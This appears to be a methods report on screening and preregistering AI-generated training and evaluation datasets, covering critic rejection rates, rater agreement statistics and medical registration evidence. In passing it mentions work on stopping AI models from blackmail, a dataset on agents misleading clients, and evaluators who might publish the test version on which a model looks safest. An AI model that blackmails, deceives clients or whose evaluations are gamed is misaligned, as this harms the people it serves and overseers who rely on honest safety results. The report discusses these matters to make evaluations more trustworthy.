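Davidson and colleagues estimated p and q from mathematics problems with known answers. They had a model subtly corrupt a copy of each answer. The critic raised expected accuracy at every level of difficulty, although harder problems required more rejections. It was less effective on the model's own mistakes than on the planted ones, perhaps because a model judges its own mistakes to be plausible.

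In the full pipeline, the critic rejected 2% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, 3% of general exam questions, 9% of school mathematics problems, 9% of questions asking for the type of a software weakness, and 61% of law exam questions. Davidson and colleagues attribute the high rejection rate in law to the generator's weakness in the subject, where it scored 57% on the real exam. This probably explains only part of the rate. If the generator was right equally often on its own questions, only 43% of them had wrong answers, so the critic must have rejected nearly a third of the questions with correct answers, perhaps some of them for other faults.

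A critic can also discard many correct items, as results on translated exams show. The model answered 1,304 questions in each of three languages, and the critic rejected 84 answers in English, 108 in Korean and 135 in Nepali. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, about 60% to 68% of the rejected answers in each language were correct. This can happen even with a decent critic. When roughly nine in ten answers are correct, a low rate of false alarms still produces more rejections than the real errors do. Accuracy still rose, from about 92% to 94% in English and from 89% to 93% in Nepali.

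### How screening undoes planned coverage

Suppose the developer of the honesty dataset wants 3,000 conversations in each of the four settings. The developer expects to lose a quarter of the candidates, so they generate 4,000 per setting.

| Setting | Candidates | Rejected | Kept | Candidates needed to keep 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 4,000 | 10% | 3,600 | 3,333 |
| Coding agent | 4,000 | 20% | 3,200 | 3,750 |
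| Computer-use agent | 4,000 | 30% | 2,800 | 4,286 |
| Several agents | 4,000 | 40% | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **16,000** | **25%** | **12,000** | **16,369** |

The dataset now has 50% more ordinary chats than conversations among several agents, but a developer who checks only the total will miss this because it is exactly 12,000. The developer can avoid the imbalance by applying the quotas after screening and generating more candidates for any setting that falls short. That takes about 16,369 candidates, only 2.3% more than before. With either method, the developer has to generate thousands of extra candidates to make up for those rejected in screening.

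Simula's published procedure would allow this shift because it keeps drawing new combinations of categories until the whole dataset reaches its target size. When the critic rejects a conversation among several agents, the next draw can come from any setting.

Applying quotas after screening restores the number of items but not their original mix, because the replacements have to pass the same critic. For example, half of the candidates with several agents might be simple and half complicated. If the critic rejects 20% of the simple ones and 60% of the complicated ones, it rejects 40% overall, and a full quota of 3,000 conversations would contain 1,000 complicated ones instead of 1,500.

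There is some evidence that critics disproportionately reject complex items. On the mathematics problems, Simula's critic tended to reject answers to problems that the model rated as more complex, even among problems that people had placed at the same level. The translated exams showed no consistent difference. Losing complex items can reduce accuracy. In school mathematics, a model trained on the most complex 40% of the data was 10% more accurate than one trained on the least complex 40%. In law, where the generator often got hard questions wrong, only the less complex items helped.

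Davidson and colleagues found that adding the critic barely changed the variety of their datasets, measured by either embeddings or taxonomy coverage. This is only mildly reassuring, because a category counts as covered if it has one item, so it could lose most of its items without affecting the coverage score. In their experiments, the critic never made the trained models worse, and it significantly improved results on the general exam while rejecting only 3% of the data. Developers should therefore keep the critic and count how many items it rejects in each cell.

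### Measuring agreement between two screeners

Cohen's kappa measures how much two screeners agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose they judge 1,000 items. Both keep 700 and both reject 150. Of the other 150, each keeps 75 that the other rejects. They agree on 85% of the items, which sounds good, but each of them keeps 775, and two people who kept 77.5% of the items at random would often agree too:

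Chance agreement = 0.775² + 0.225² = 0.651

κ = (0.85 − 0.651) ÷ (1 − 0.651) ≈ 0.57

The screeners' agreement was 57% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. At least one screener rejected 300 items, but both rejected only half of those. The dataset will contain 850 items if one screener's vote is enough to keep an item, and 700 if both must vote to keep it.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items get the same verdict. Suppose both screeners keep 840 items, both reject 10, and again disagree on 150. They agree on 85%, but kappa falls to 0.04. Huotala and colleagues chose Gwet's AC1 to avoid this problem. AC1 is 0.77 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, which makes the second pair look slightly better although they agreed on hardly any rejections. If some cells have very low rejection rates and others very high ones, a protocol should report all four counts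 for each cell so that readers don't depend on either statistic.

High agreement can also reflect easy criteria. Rao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 for their full-text screening, but most of their exclusions were for lack of peer review, which is easy to look up. Two people deciding whether an agent misled a client would probably agree less often.

### Why two copies of a model are weak evidence

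Suppose a critic treats the third condition, that the reply states the fact, as met whenever the reply mentions the tests. A second copy of the critic with the same prompt will probably make the same mistake. Both copies will keep the same dishonest conversations, and kappa will be close to 1. Their agreement shows that the critic is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the critic is right.

Researchers have estimated how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

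n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check AI-generated labels for online shopping. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. By the same formula, two judges from one family are worth about 1.3, and two from different families about 1.5. Using a different company's model as the second screener therefore helps, though less than one might hope.

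Other panels gave similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. About half of these shared errors came from overusing a single label. Errors in the same direction are especially bad for coverage because they can remove or admit a whole type of item.

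Models can make the same errors without sharing a flaw. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one test on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label, but notes that differences in item difficulty can produce the same clustering. Some of the human labels may also be wrong.

People can have a similar problem. When Zabaleta and Lin repeated some of their labelling 8 to 12 weeks later, 99.6% of the decisions on abstracts matched the first round. They acknowledge that this measures consistency, not agreement between independent people. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* (2026), a study registered by researchers in Toronto, will compare repeated runs of one model with different models and with human reviewers. The researchers expect to publish in mid-2027.

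### Language models as screeners in systematic reviews

Systematic reviews offer the best evidence on how well language models apply written criteria, because researchers can compare the models' decisions with human reviewers' decisions. Huotala and colleagues ran eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,726 papers and compared them with seven older models. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports tests of 515 prompts with downloadable models on four reviews published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of their best models and prompts.

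| Study | Design | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huotala and colleagues | Seven older models, 24 software reviews | 51% | 58% |
| Huotala and colleagues | Eight newer models, same papers | 41% | 64% |
| *Prompt engineering of large language models* | 515 prompts, four medical reviews | 84% | 19% |
| Zabaleta and Lin | Combined vote, one review | 100% | 28% |

Much of the variation reflects a choice between missing relevant papers and keeping irrelevant ones. Zabaleta and Lin picked the most precise combination that missed nothing in their test set. When they accepted a recall of 98%, precision rose from 28% to 41%. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* also prioritized recall when refining its prompts. Two of its three models kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in each of five reviews, and the third kept 77% to 89%. *Compact large language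 models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* defends this preference on the grounds that a reviewer can discard an irrelevant paper later but may never learn about a missing one.

The newer models in the software test were stricter than the older ones but no better overall. Most of them ran with little reasoning, so this isn't the best current models can do. The choice of review affected the results more than the choice of model. On the full set of 34,528 papers, the average share of relevant papers that models missed ranged from 18% to 85% across reviews. A developer who tests a critic in one cell should therefore be cautious about assuming it works in another.

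High agreement between models can be misleading. In the same test, nine of the models had an average AC1 of 0.83 with one another, yet each missed between 36% and 59% of the papers that human reviewers had included.

### Checking a critic without a reference set

None of these recall figures transfers directly to generated data. Measuring recall requires a list of the items a screener should have kept, and no one has made that list for newly generated conversations. The proportions also differ. In reviews, most candidates are irrelevant, and Madeyski and colleagues describe a model that was 96% accurate but found none of 172 relevant papers. Most generated candidates may be sound, but accuracy can still mislead. If 10% of the ordinary chats are bad, a critic that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the bad ones.

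The advice on writing criteria probably transfers, because applying a written rule to a text is much the same task in both cases. The advice on documentation probably transfers too. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, Moenck and colleagues) proposes a 14-item checklist that includes each model's version and the full prompts, and a developer could report the same details about a critic.

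To measure errors, a developer has to create a small reference set. One way is to plant mistakes in sound conversations, as Davidson and colleagues did with mathematics answers, and count how many the critic catches. This will probably overstate the share of natural mistakes the critic would catch, since their critic did better on planted ones. Another way is to have people label a sample. With enough labels, a developer could train a dedicated screener. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports an 81% improvement in a small model's F1 score, which balances precision and recall. But the training drew on human ratings of more than 8,500 abstracts from the same review.

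An easier check is to read a random sample of what the critic rejected. Zabaleta and Lin read 500 of the 36,816 unread records that their models had rejected, and found two (0.4%) that had been wrongly rejected. At that rate, they lost about 147 papers across all the rejected records, compared with the 1,819 they found. Recall was therefore probably nearer 93% than the 100% in their test set, although an estimate based on two mistakes is very rough.

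In the honesty example, the critic rejected 400 ordinary chats and 1,600 multi-agent conversations. Suppose a person reads 100 rejected conversations from each setting and finds that 5 of the ordinary chats and 30 of the multi-agent conversations were sound. The critic has wrongly rejected about 20 ordinary chats and 480 multi-agent conversations. The developer should look up the reason codes for the 30 sound multi-agent conversations, rewrite the condition that caused most of the mistakes, and record the change as an amendment. If only 5 were sound in each setting, the critic is probably working, and the developer should improve the generator's prompts for multi-agent conversations.

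## Fixing the protocol before generation

Recording a change as an amendment only helps if readers can see the version it replaced. Suppose the developer of the honesty dataset rewrites the condition that rejected too many multi-agent conversations. Without a dated copy of the old condition, nobody outside the team can tell whether the developer chose the new wording before or after seeing which conversations it would accept. Registration provides that copy, but the entry for a generated dataset needs to be longer than one for a medical review, because the developer decides how a model writes the items as well as which ones to keep.

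### What a registration should contain

The middle column below gives possible entries for the honesty dataset. The right-hand column gives a change that readers could easily miss without that entry.

| Part | Example entry | Change that readers could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teach a model to report facts under pressure | Presenting the data as general safety training |
| Map | Version 1.2, with all 800 cells listed | Deleting a language that proved difficult |
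| Quotas | 15 accepted conversations per cell | Settling for nine in the hard cells |
| Generator and critic | Exact versions and dates of access | Switching to a more lenient critic |
| Prompts | Full text, including the critic's prompt | Adding a sentence that produces easier cases |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the output is), length limit, random seeds | Cutting off long conversations |
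| Retries | Three attempts after a refusal, then a reason code | Retrying only in some cells |
| Criteria | Conditions F1 to F4, with borderline examples | Accepting half-truths in Hindi but not in English |
| Stopping rule | 15 accepted or 100 candidates per cell | Stopping when the total reaches 12,000 |
| Planned audits | Read 100 rejected conversations per setting | Auditing only the settings that went well |
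| Pilot runs | Six prompt versions, two generators, 900 conversations | Presenting the sixth attempt as the first |

The limit of 100 candidates per cell allows for bad luck. If the critic accepts one candidate in five, filling a cell takes 75 candidates on average. A limit of 75 would leave nearly half of these cells short, while a limit of 100 would leave about 8% short.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template with many of the same entries. It is for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants, so it has no map or quotas. Researchers give the date of access and the exact model identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", because a company can change how a model behaves without changing its name. They copy every prompt word for word. If a model scores the answers, they register its version and prompt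 too, and say what they will do if it refuses to score an answer. They confirm that they have not started collecting data.

The template's section on pilot runs covers how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Vaccaro's example is a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one. Readers need to know about this, even though it is not misconduct. If none of the prompts had a real effect, and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing to have one, the chance that at least one would look successful is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

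### How much the choices can change a result

To show what researchers could do with this freedom, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications, each defensible. For each one she calculated an index that is 0 when the anchor has no effect and usually lies between 0.3 and 0.6 for people.

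The index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor, or that they move away from the anchor. They could even have picked three models that agreed, each from a different company, and presented the agreement as a robustness check.

The full range is probably wider than a careful researcher could defend. Each specification uses only one question, and averaging over all five would remove some of the extremes. Part of the spread may also come from real differences between the models. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor. The simulation still shows that a result from one specification is hard to interpret unless readers know how the researcher chose that specification.

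Scoring choices can change how two systems compare even when their outputs stay the same. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) compared two systems that extract relationships between people, places and other entities from documents. They measured how much worse each system did when a relationship spanned several sentences, keeping the predictions fixed and changing only the answer key. With the original key, this drop was 0.031 larger for the first system. With a corrected key, it was 0.005 smaller, a difference too small to show which system had the larger drop. Across all their comparisons for this kind of task, they found thirteen reversals, ten of which came from the choice of threshold for counting a prediction.

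A developer who reports coverage has similar choices. Three possible critics, three minimum scores, four maps and two models for assigning items to cells give 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 coverage figures for the same candidates, and the developer can publish the highest. The registration should therefore include the map and the minimum scores, even though they seem less important than the generator.

### Cheap experiments and arbitrary specifications

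Some researchers see little point in registering cheap experiments. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". They think registration suits expensive experiments, which researchers can't keep repeating until they get the result they want.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because the expense of recruiting people no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. She points out that reanalysing published studies also costs almost nothing, yet medical researchers widely support registering reviews in PROSPERO.

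Vaccaro argues that published code lets others repeat the final version of an experiment but doesn't reveal the versions that came before it. Vaccaro is responding to a better version of the objection, that researchers could just publish their code because experiments that are easy to run are easy to check. The response is even stronger for generated datasets, because outsiders can rerun the pipeline only while the same generator and critic are available, and developers often use internal models that outsiders can never run.

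The other objection is that any single specification is arbitrary, so fixing one in advance does not make it representative. Vaccaro accepts this limitation but says researchers can register a set of specifications and a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. For the honesty dataset, the developer could register both the five-language and fifteen-language maps and promise to report coverage on each, so readers would see both 77.5% and 25.8%. The developer would still choose both maps, but could no longer pick between them after seeing the figures.

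### Hashes and timestamps

A developer may have good reasons to keep a protocol private for a while. Evaluation prompts become less useful if they end up in training data, and a protocol for data about biological weapons could help the wrong people. A cryptographic hash lets the developer prove later what the protocol contained without showing it to anyone now:

1. The developer runs the finished file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same characters, but changing one quota from 15 to 14 gives completely different ones.
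2. The developer sends the characters to an independent party that records when they arrived. This can be a public register or a timestamping service that signs the hash together with the time.
3. When the developer later releases the protocol, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the recorded characters.

Nobody has published a practical way to create a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match shows that the protocol existed in exactly this form at the recorded time. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but someone who knows most of a short protocol could guess the rest and check each guess against the hash. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

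The hash's timestamp has to come from someone other than the developer. Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of files, takes the date of each change from the author's own computer, which the author can set to any date. If the hash exists only in the developer's private repository, the developer could rebuild the repository with earlier dates. The hash may still help colleagues within the company, but outsiders have to trust the company about the date. A public repository is better if its host keeps its own record of when files arrived.

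Even an independent timestamp shows only that the protocol existed by a certain time, not that generation started afterwards. A developer could partly address this by using a public random number released after registration to choose prompt details such as professions and locations. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so prompts that match it must be newer than the registration. The same number could determine which rejected conversations the auditors read. For evaluations, the simplest solution is to test a model released after registration. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) cites a study that committed to testing the first eligible model released after its plan, and describes this as a stronger standard than its own.

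### Amendments

Some changes are unavoidable. A company may withdraw the generator halfway through a run, or a criterion may turn out to mean different things in French and Hindi. An amendment should give the date, the old and new wording, the reason, what the developer had already seen, and what happens to the items screened so far. If the developer loosens a criterion, the critic has to screen every earlier candidate again. Otherwise, the conversations in cells filled early will have passed a stricter test than those in cells filled late.

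The most informative of these entries is what the developer had seen before making the change. A developer who rewrites a condition after reading 30 wrongly rejected conversations is fixing a mistake, but if the rewrite follows a disappointing test score from the current dataset, the developer may be choosing whichever rule improves the score.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, give a good example of an amendment made after seeing results. Their small language model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", then lost the rule later in the same run. Adding examples of the rule throughout training failed to restore it. They then realised that about a third of the examples had arrived after the model lost the rule, which might have been too late. Before running anything new, they registered an amendment that moved all the examples to the period before the loss and stated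 what each possible outcome would mean. None of the three new runs restored the rule. Readers can see that Li and Sreedhar had the idea after the first result but registered it before testing it.

A developer can also plan for some problems in advance. Xu and Chen had a rule for changing graphics processors during a study. When their account ran out of money and the provider shut down their machine, they moved to another one, reran 900 earlier calls for each of three models, and got identical output. A coverage protocol could include a similar check for the generator, such as repeating 50 fixed prompts each week and comparing the results. Models running on a company's servers don't always give the same output for the same prompt, so the protocol would need to state how much difference is acceptable.

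Readers can learn little from the number of amendments alone. Lu and colleagues logged 147, each with a date, which could reflect either a chaotic study or a very thorough record. They help readers tell the difference by labelling choices they made after the freeze as exploratory, including how close two methods had to be to count as equivalent.

### Registered studies in machine learning

A registration is more useful to readers when it includes failures, as Li and Sreedhar's full record does. They committed each prediction, measure and threshold to version control before reading the relevant results, and later released the file. Of 42 predictions, 22 were correct and 12 were wrong. They could not score the other 8 because a measurement or an intervention failed a validity check they had also registered.

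The wrong predictions include the main one about restoring the lost rule. The rule did not come back even when the training data contained three times as many examples as a model needed to keep it in another dataset. Li and Sreedhar also predicted that a control test would break down at the highest dose of one intervention. It held up, which made their other results easier to trust, but they still recorded the prediction as wrong. They also trained 18 more models and left the results unread so they could test two further predictions on them later.

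Even this detailed registration left some terms undefined. Li and Sreedhar had to decide what "within noise" meant when scoring one prediction, though they did so before calculating the verdict. A coverage protocol will probably have the same problem with words such as "realistic" and "near-duplicate". One way to find these terms is to ask someone who has not seen the code to write the scoring program from the protocol's text. Li and Sreedhar did something similar for one experiment. They wrote a second scoring program from the registered text and required it to agree with the first on invented data.

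Automatic enforcement is hard to set up reliably. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) describes a research programme run largely by an AI agent. A small program was supposed to stop the agent from building or publishing a paper if the registration was missing or newer than the final experiment. Months later, Lu found that none of the project's current settings files activated the program, and found no evidence that it had ever run.

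Lu concludes that switching the program on as written would have been worse than leaving it off. Its detector for numerical claims found none in the paper's own manuscript, which is full of numbers, but did find one in the phrase "50K tokens" because it read the K as kelvin. The program would have approved almost anything while giving people a reason to trust the result. A developer who automates such checks should therefore test them with deliberate violations, for example by lowering one quota in a copy of the protocol and seeing whether the pipeline still starts.

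Xu and Chen ran four registered studies of harnesses (the prompts, settings and parsers that surround a model). In the fourth, they missed one of their own steps when they did not commit a set of hashes before the first call of the replication stage. They still published the results but labelled all of them descriptive, including those the plan had treated as tests. This penalty is sensible because it keeps the data available while withdrawing the stronger claim. A coverage protocol could treat a dataset registered late the same way by calling its coverage figures exploratory.

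Registration does not reveal errors in the work. Lu registered a test that required a correlation of at least 0.40 between two measurements, and it passed with 0.52. Lu later found that filler text took up an average of 84% of the positions in the data behind one measurement. Without the filler, the correlation was 0.05. In the work that led to Xu and Chen's studies, the software was sending the model the correct answers along with the questions. A replication did not reveal this because it used the same software. Repeating a flawed run will usually repeat the flaw, so the planned audits in a coverage protocol need to include reading the exact text that goes into the generator and critic.

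A team can also register a plan that is impossible to carry out. Lu's plan for another experiment called for a million tokens from a text collection that turned out to contain only 247,289. A short pilot would have exposed the problem before the plan was final.

### A staged protocol for training data

Developers improve training data by trial and error, so fixing the whole protocol at the start would be a mistake. If Kutasov and colleagues had kept to their first method for stopping blackmail, they would have ended with misbehaviour at 15% and never found the small set of advice conversations that worked far better. Reviewers who change their methods after seeing the studies may bias the answer to a factual question, whereas a better prompt found halfway through generation usually just improves the data.

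Freezing a protocol too early can also lock in a poor choice. In a later study of the effect of model size, Lu registered one of three measures of how attention declines with distance before any data existed. Of the three, the registered measure varied the least with model size. A developer who registers quotas without a pilot could similarly find that half the cells make no sense.

A possible solution is to leave exploration free, then freeze the coverage and the criteria for the final run. Xu and Chen followed part of this order in their first study of harnesses. They ran a pilot on 700 questions, froze the rules, and only then used the questions reserved for replication and the final test. Their search for good harnesses was less free than exploration would be here, because the plan gave it a fixed budget and a separate set of questions. For training data, the stages could be:

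1. **Exploration.** The developer changes prompts, generators, criteria and the map as often as needed, and trains small models on the results. The only duties are to log what the team tried and to stay away from the final evaluations.
2. **Freeze.** The developer registers every part in the table above, including a summary of the exploration log.
3. **Final run.** The generator fills the cells and the critic applies the frozen criteria. The developer may still rewrite a generator prompt under conditions set in the registration.
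4. **Report.** The developer publishes the number of candidates, rejections and accepted items for each cell, along with all amendments and unfilled quotas.

The conditions in the third stage can follow Vaccaro's template, which allows staged designs if researchers write the decision rules beforehand. In her example, researchers agree to use harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. The honesty protocol could allow the developer to rewrite its generator prompt once if a cell has fewer than five accepted conversations after 40 candidates, and require it to stop and report the shortfall if the cell is still short after 100.

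In this design, the developer can change the generator's prompt under a registered rule to try to get better candidates, because they still have to meet the same standard. Loosening the critic's prompt requires an amendment and a new round of screening, because a quota of 15 conversations in that cell would no longer be equivalent to 15 in another.

Good conversations from the exploration stage can enter the final dataset if they pass the frozen criteria and are labeled as exploratory. The developer should exclude them from reported acceptance rates because the team wrote the criteria after reading them, so they will probably pass more often than new candidates.

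If a model trained on the finished dataset behaves badly, the developer can return to exploration and register a second version of the protocol. The records of earlier versions should stay public, since readers who see only the latest one can't tell how many attempts came before it.

A frozen protocol still reflects the exploration that came before it. Xu and Chen report that they changed their main set of comparisons twice after seeing some pilot results, before they froze it. A developer might likewise drop Swahili from the map because the pilot went poorly. The staged protocol allows this, but the log should show that the map once included Swahili. It is uncertain whether developers would keep such logs honestly, and nobody appears to have tried the full design on a training dataset.

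### Stricter rules for evaluations

Trial and error is more dangerous for evaluations than for training data, because an evaluation produces a claim about a model. A prompt that a developer found on the fifteenth attempt can still produce useful training data. But if an evaluator tries fifteen versions of a test and publishes the one on which the model looks safest, the score is misleading even if every conversation in the test is well written.

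Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a full procedure for evaluations in six phases:

1. **Goals.** The evaluators state why they are testing the system and what would count as a successful evaluation.
2. **Design.** They compare the available methods, choose one and specify the analysis.
3. **Plan.** They set the timeline and resources, then register everything decided so far in a repository that records the date.
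4. **Data collection.** They run pilots, then the full test.
5. **Analysis.** They carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions.** They complete the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

The registration can be public or go only to selected reviewers. Carro and colleagues prefer feedback at this point partly because it makes cheating harder. Evaluators who have secretly finished the study will struggle to make even a small change that a reviewer requests. For models still in development, Carro and colleagues suggest naming in advance which tests evaluators will use to track progress and which they will save for the finished model.

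Carro and colleagues run pilots after registration and document any adjustments, while Vaccaro expects researchers to run pilots before registration and disclose them. Vaccaro's order seems better for generated evaluations. Small changes to an auditor's background material had large and unpredictable effects in the Petri experiments on coding agents, so a plan written without a pilot would probably need many amendments.

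The evidence that PREP-Eval works in practice is thin. Carro and colleagues apply it to six cases, five of them existing studies reworked into its format and one hypothetical. One of the six concerns the diversity and coverage of test cases. Together they show that the format can accommodate different kinds of evaluation, but not whether registering first makes an evaluation more reliable. Carro and colleagues also advise against using PREP-Eval for very urgent tests, purely exploratory work and routine evaluations with settled methods.

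A registration should also state what evidence would change the evaluators' minds. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under one criterion, a report should give the conditions that would falsify its conclusions and state whether the company registered them in advance. The wording apparently lets a company meet this criterion by giving the conditions and admitting that it did not register them. This is weaker than requiring registration, but readers can at least tell whether the conditions were registered.

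The same idea works for claims about coverage. The developer of the honesty dataset could register that it will call the map adequate only if at most 3 of the 60 held-out incident reports fit no cell. In the earlier example, 12 reports fit no cell, so the developer would have to say that the map failed. Without the condition, the developer could easily describe the same result as 80% coverage of real incidents.

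When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. The independent party can judge whether the protocol was any good, which complements a hash showing that the developer did not change it.

The table compares rules that would suit the two kinds of data.

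| Question | Training data | Evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Can the generator's prompt change after the freeze? | Yes, under registered rules | No; a new prompt means a new version of the test |
| Can the criteria change? | Yes, by amendment, with new screening of all items | Only before anyone sees the tested model's results |
| Can pilot items enter the final set? | Yes, with a label | No |
| Can results from the trained or tested model guide changes? | Yes, in the next version | No |
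| When does the work stop? | When each cell reaches its quota or its limit | After a fixed number of items and runs |
| Who should hold the protocol? | A public register, or the developer with a timestamped hash | A public register or an independent party |

A developer who makes both training and evaluation data from the same map should finish and freeze the evaluation before exploring training recipes, and ideally give it to a separate team. During exploration, the training team can use a second set of test conversations that it is free to look at. If it used the final evaluation to choose between recipes, it would gradually select data that suit those particular questions.

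## What registration has achieved in medicine

Nobody appears to have measured whether registering a protocol improves a generated dataset. Medical researchers have used large public registers for clinical trials since 2000 and for systematic reviews since 2011, so their experience is the best available guide.

Registration could help in three ways. It could prevent bias, because researchers who have committed to a plan may be less willing to change it to suit their results. It could let readers detect bias by comparing the plan with the publication. It could also improve planning, because writing a protocol makes a team think about problems early, even if nobody else reads it. Bias can be detected this way only if a reader makes the comparison, and registration probably prevents bias only if the team expects someone to do so.

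### What PROSPERO checks

PROSPERO, the register of review protocols, published 359 records in its first year. By December 2024 it held 306,444 and was adding about 215 a day, according to the University of York's *Number of systematic reviews registered in PROSPERO passes 300,000* (2025).

A PROSPERO record shows that a plan existed, but not that the plan was good. Booth, Mitchell and colleagues (2020) explain in *An assessment of the extent to which the contents of PROSPERO records …* that PROSPERO checked submissions for sense but not for methodological rigour. The University of York announced in *A new and improved PROSPERO website has been launched!* (2025) that, since a redesign in March 2025, the site publishes each submission automatically once all the record's authors have approved it.

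The timing of registration matters more than the checks. Since October 2019, PROSPERO's *Inclusion criteria* have required authors to register before extracting data from studies. Of the 433 records from 2018 that Booth and colleagues assessed, 95 came from teams that had started or finished extraction, and only 96 from teams that had not begun their review. The newer rule still lets authors register after screening, when they know which studies they will include. With generated data, this would be like registering the inclusion criteria after reading the candidates.

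Registration records also leave out a lot. Booth and colleagues compared records that had no separate protocol against a guideline for reporting protocols. The records gave full information on only 25% of the recommended items. Most (89%) stated complete eligibility criteria, but only 21% included a draft search strategy. A record with similar gaps for the honesty dataset would list the conditions for accepting a conversation but omit the prompts that produced the candidates.

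### Comparing registered and unregistered reviews

*Majority of systematic reviews published in high-impact journals neglected to register* (2017) is the most direct test of whether registration prevents bias in reviews. It covers 284 reviews from ten leading medical journals, of which 60 (21%) had registered protocols. The researchers looked for outcome reporting bias, which occurs when authors choose what to report based on the results. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.86), where 1 would mean that registered and unregistered reviews had the same odds of bias.

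This interval is compatible with registration roughly halving the rate of bias, making no difference, or being associated with a rate about 50% higher. Suppose that 30% of unregistered reviews were biased, a figure invented for this example. The odds of bias would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the interval's lower limit, 0.39, gives odds of 0.17, so 14% of registered reviews would be biased. Multiplying by the upper limit, 1.86, gives odds of 0.80, or 44%.

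The researchers found no evidence that registration reduced bias. This is only weak evidence that registration doesn't work, because a study with just 60 registered reviews could easily miss a large benefit.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

The evidence on detection is much better, because registers have let researchers count thousands of departures from plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) combined 89 articles that had compared plans with publications. Most of these comparisons concerned outcomes. A study's primary outcome is the main result it sets out to measure. In one case, researchers registered patients' sharpness of vision at six months as the primary outcome, then published the share of patients who became short-sighted over three years.

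On average, an estimated 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome. These ranges show the uncertainty in the average, and the results of individual surveys varied far more. For primary outcomes, the result of another similar survey would probably fall between 10% and 68% (the prediction interval). A developer therefore can't assume that about a third of registered datasets would depart from their plans.

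Many of these discrepancies may have been disclosed, in which case they are little cause for concern. Of the 89 articles, 57 did not report whether discrepancies had been disclosed, and the TARG group warns that its estimates include both disclosed and undisclosed ones. In the articles that did report on disclosure, on average only 4% to 19% of the studies with a changed outcome disclosed a change.

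Almost all of this evidence comes from medicine. Seven articles on psychology, economics, dentistry and physiotherapy suggest that changes to primary outcomes may be more common in those fields, but the difference could be due to chance.

Systematic reviewers also change their plans. In *Bias due to selective inclusion and reporting of outcomes and analyses* (2014), Page, McKenzie and colleagues combined four studies of Cochrane reviews and found that 38% of 485 reviews had added, dropped, promoted or demoted an outcome after the protocol. In *A third of systematic reviews changed or did not specify the primary outcome* (2016), Tricco, Cogo and colleagues compared 96 published reviews with their PROSPERO records. The primary outcomes differed in 31 reviews, and only one of these gave a reason. Some of the mismatches may not be real changes, because 37 of the publications did not name a primary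 outcome and the researchers had to infer one.

A newer study found fewer changes. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (Santos, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews of treatments that use low-level lasers and LEDs. Of 129 registered reviews, 29 departed from their protocols, most often by searching an extra database, and only five changed their planned outcomes. Practice may have improved since the earlier studies, or the researchers may have compared outcomes less strictly.

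Registers can also reveal work that was never published. According to *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, which looked at reviews of animal studies, only half of the registered protocols led to a publication. Some teams may have withheld unwelcome results, while others probably ran out of time or money. Without the register, outsiders would not know the unpublished reviews had been planned. For AI evaluations, this could be the most useful kind of detection, since a company can abandon an embarrassing test without telling anyone.

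### Do the changes favour impressive results?

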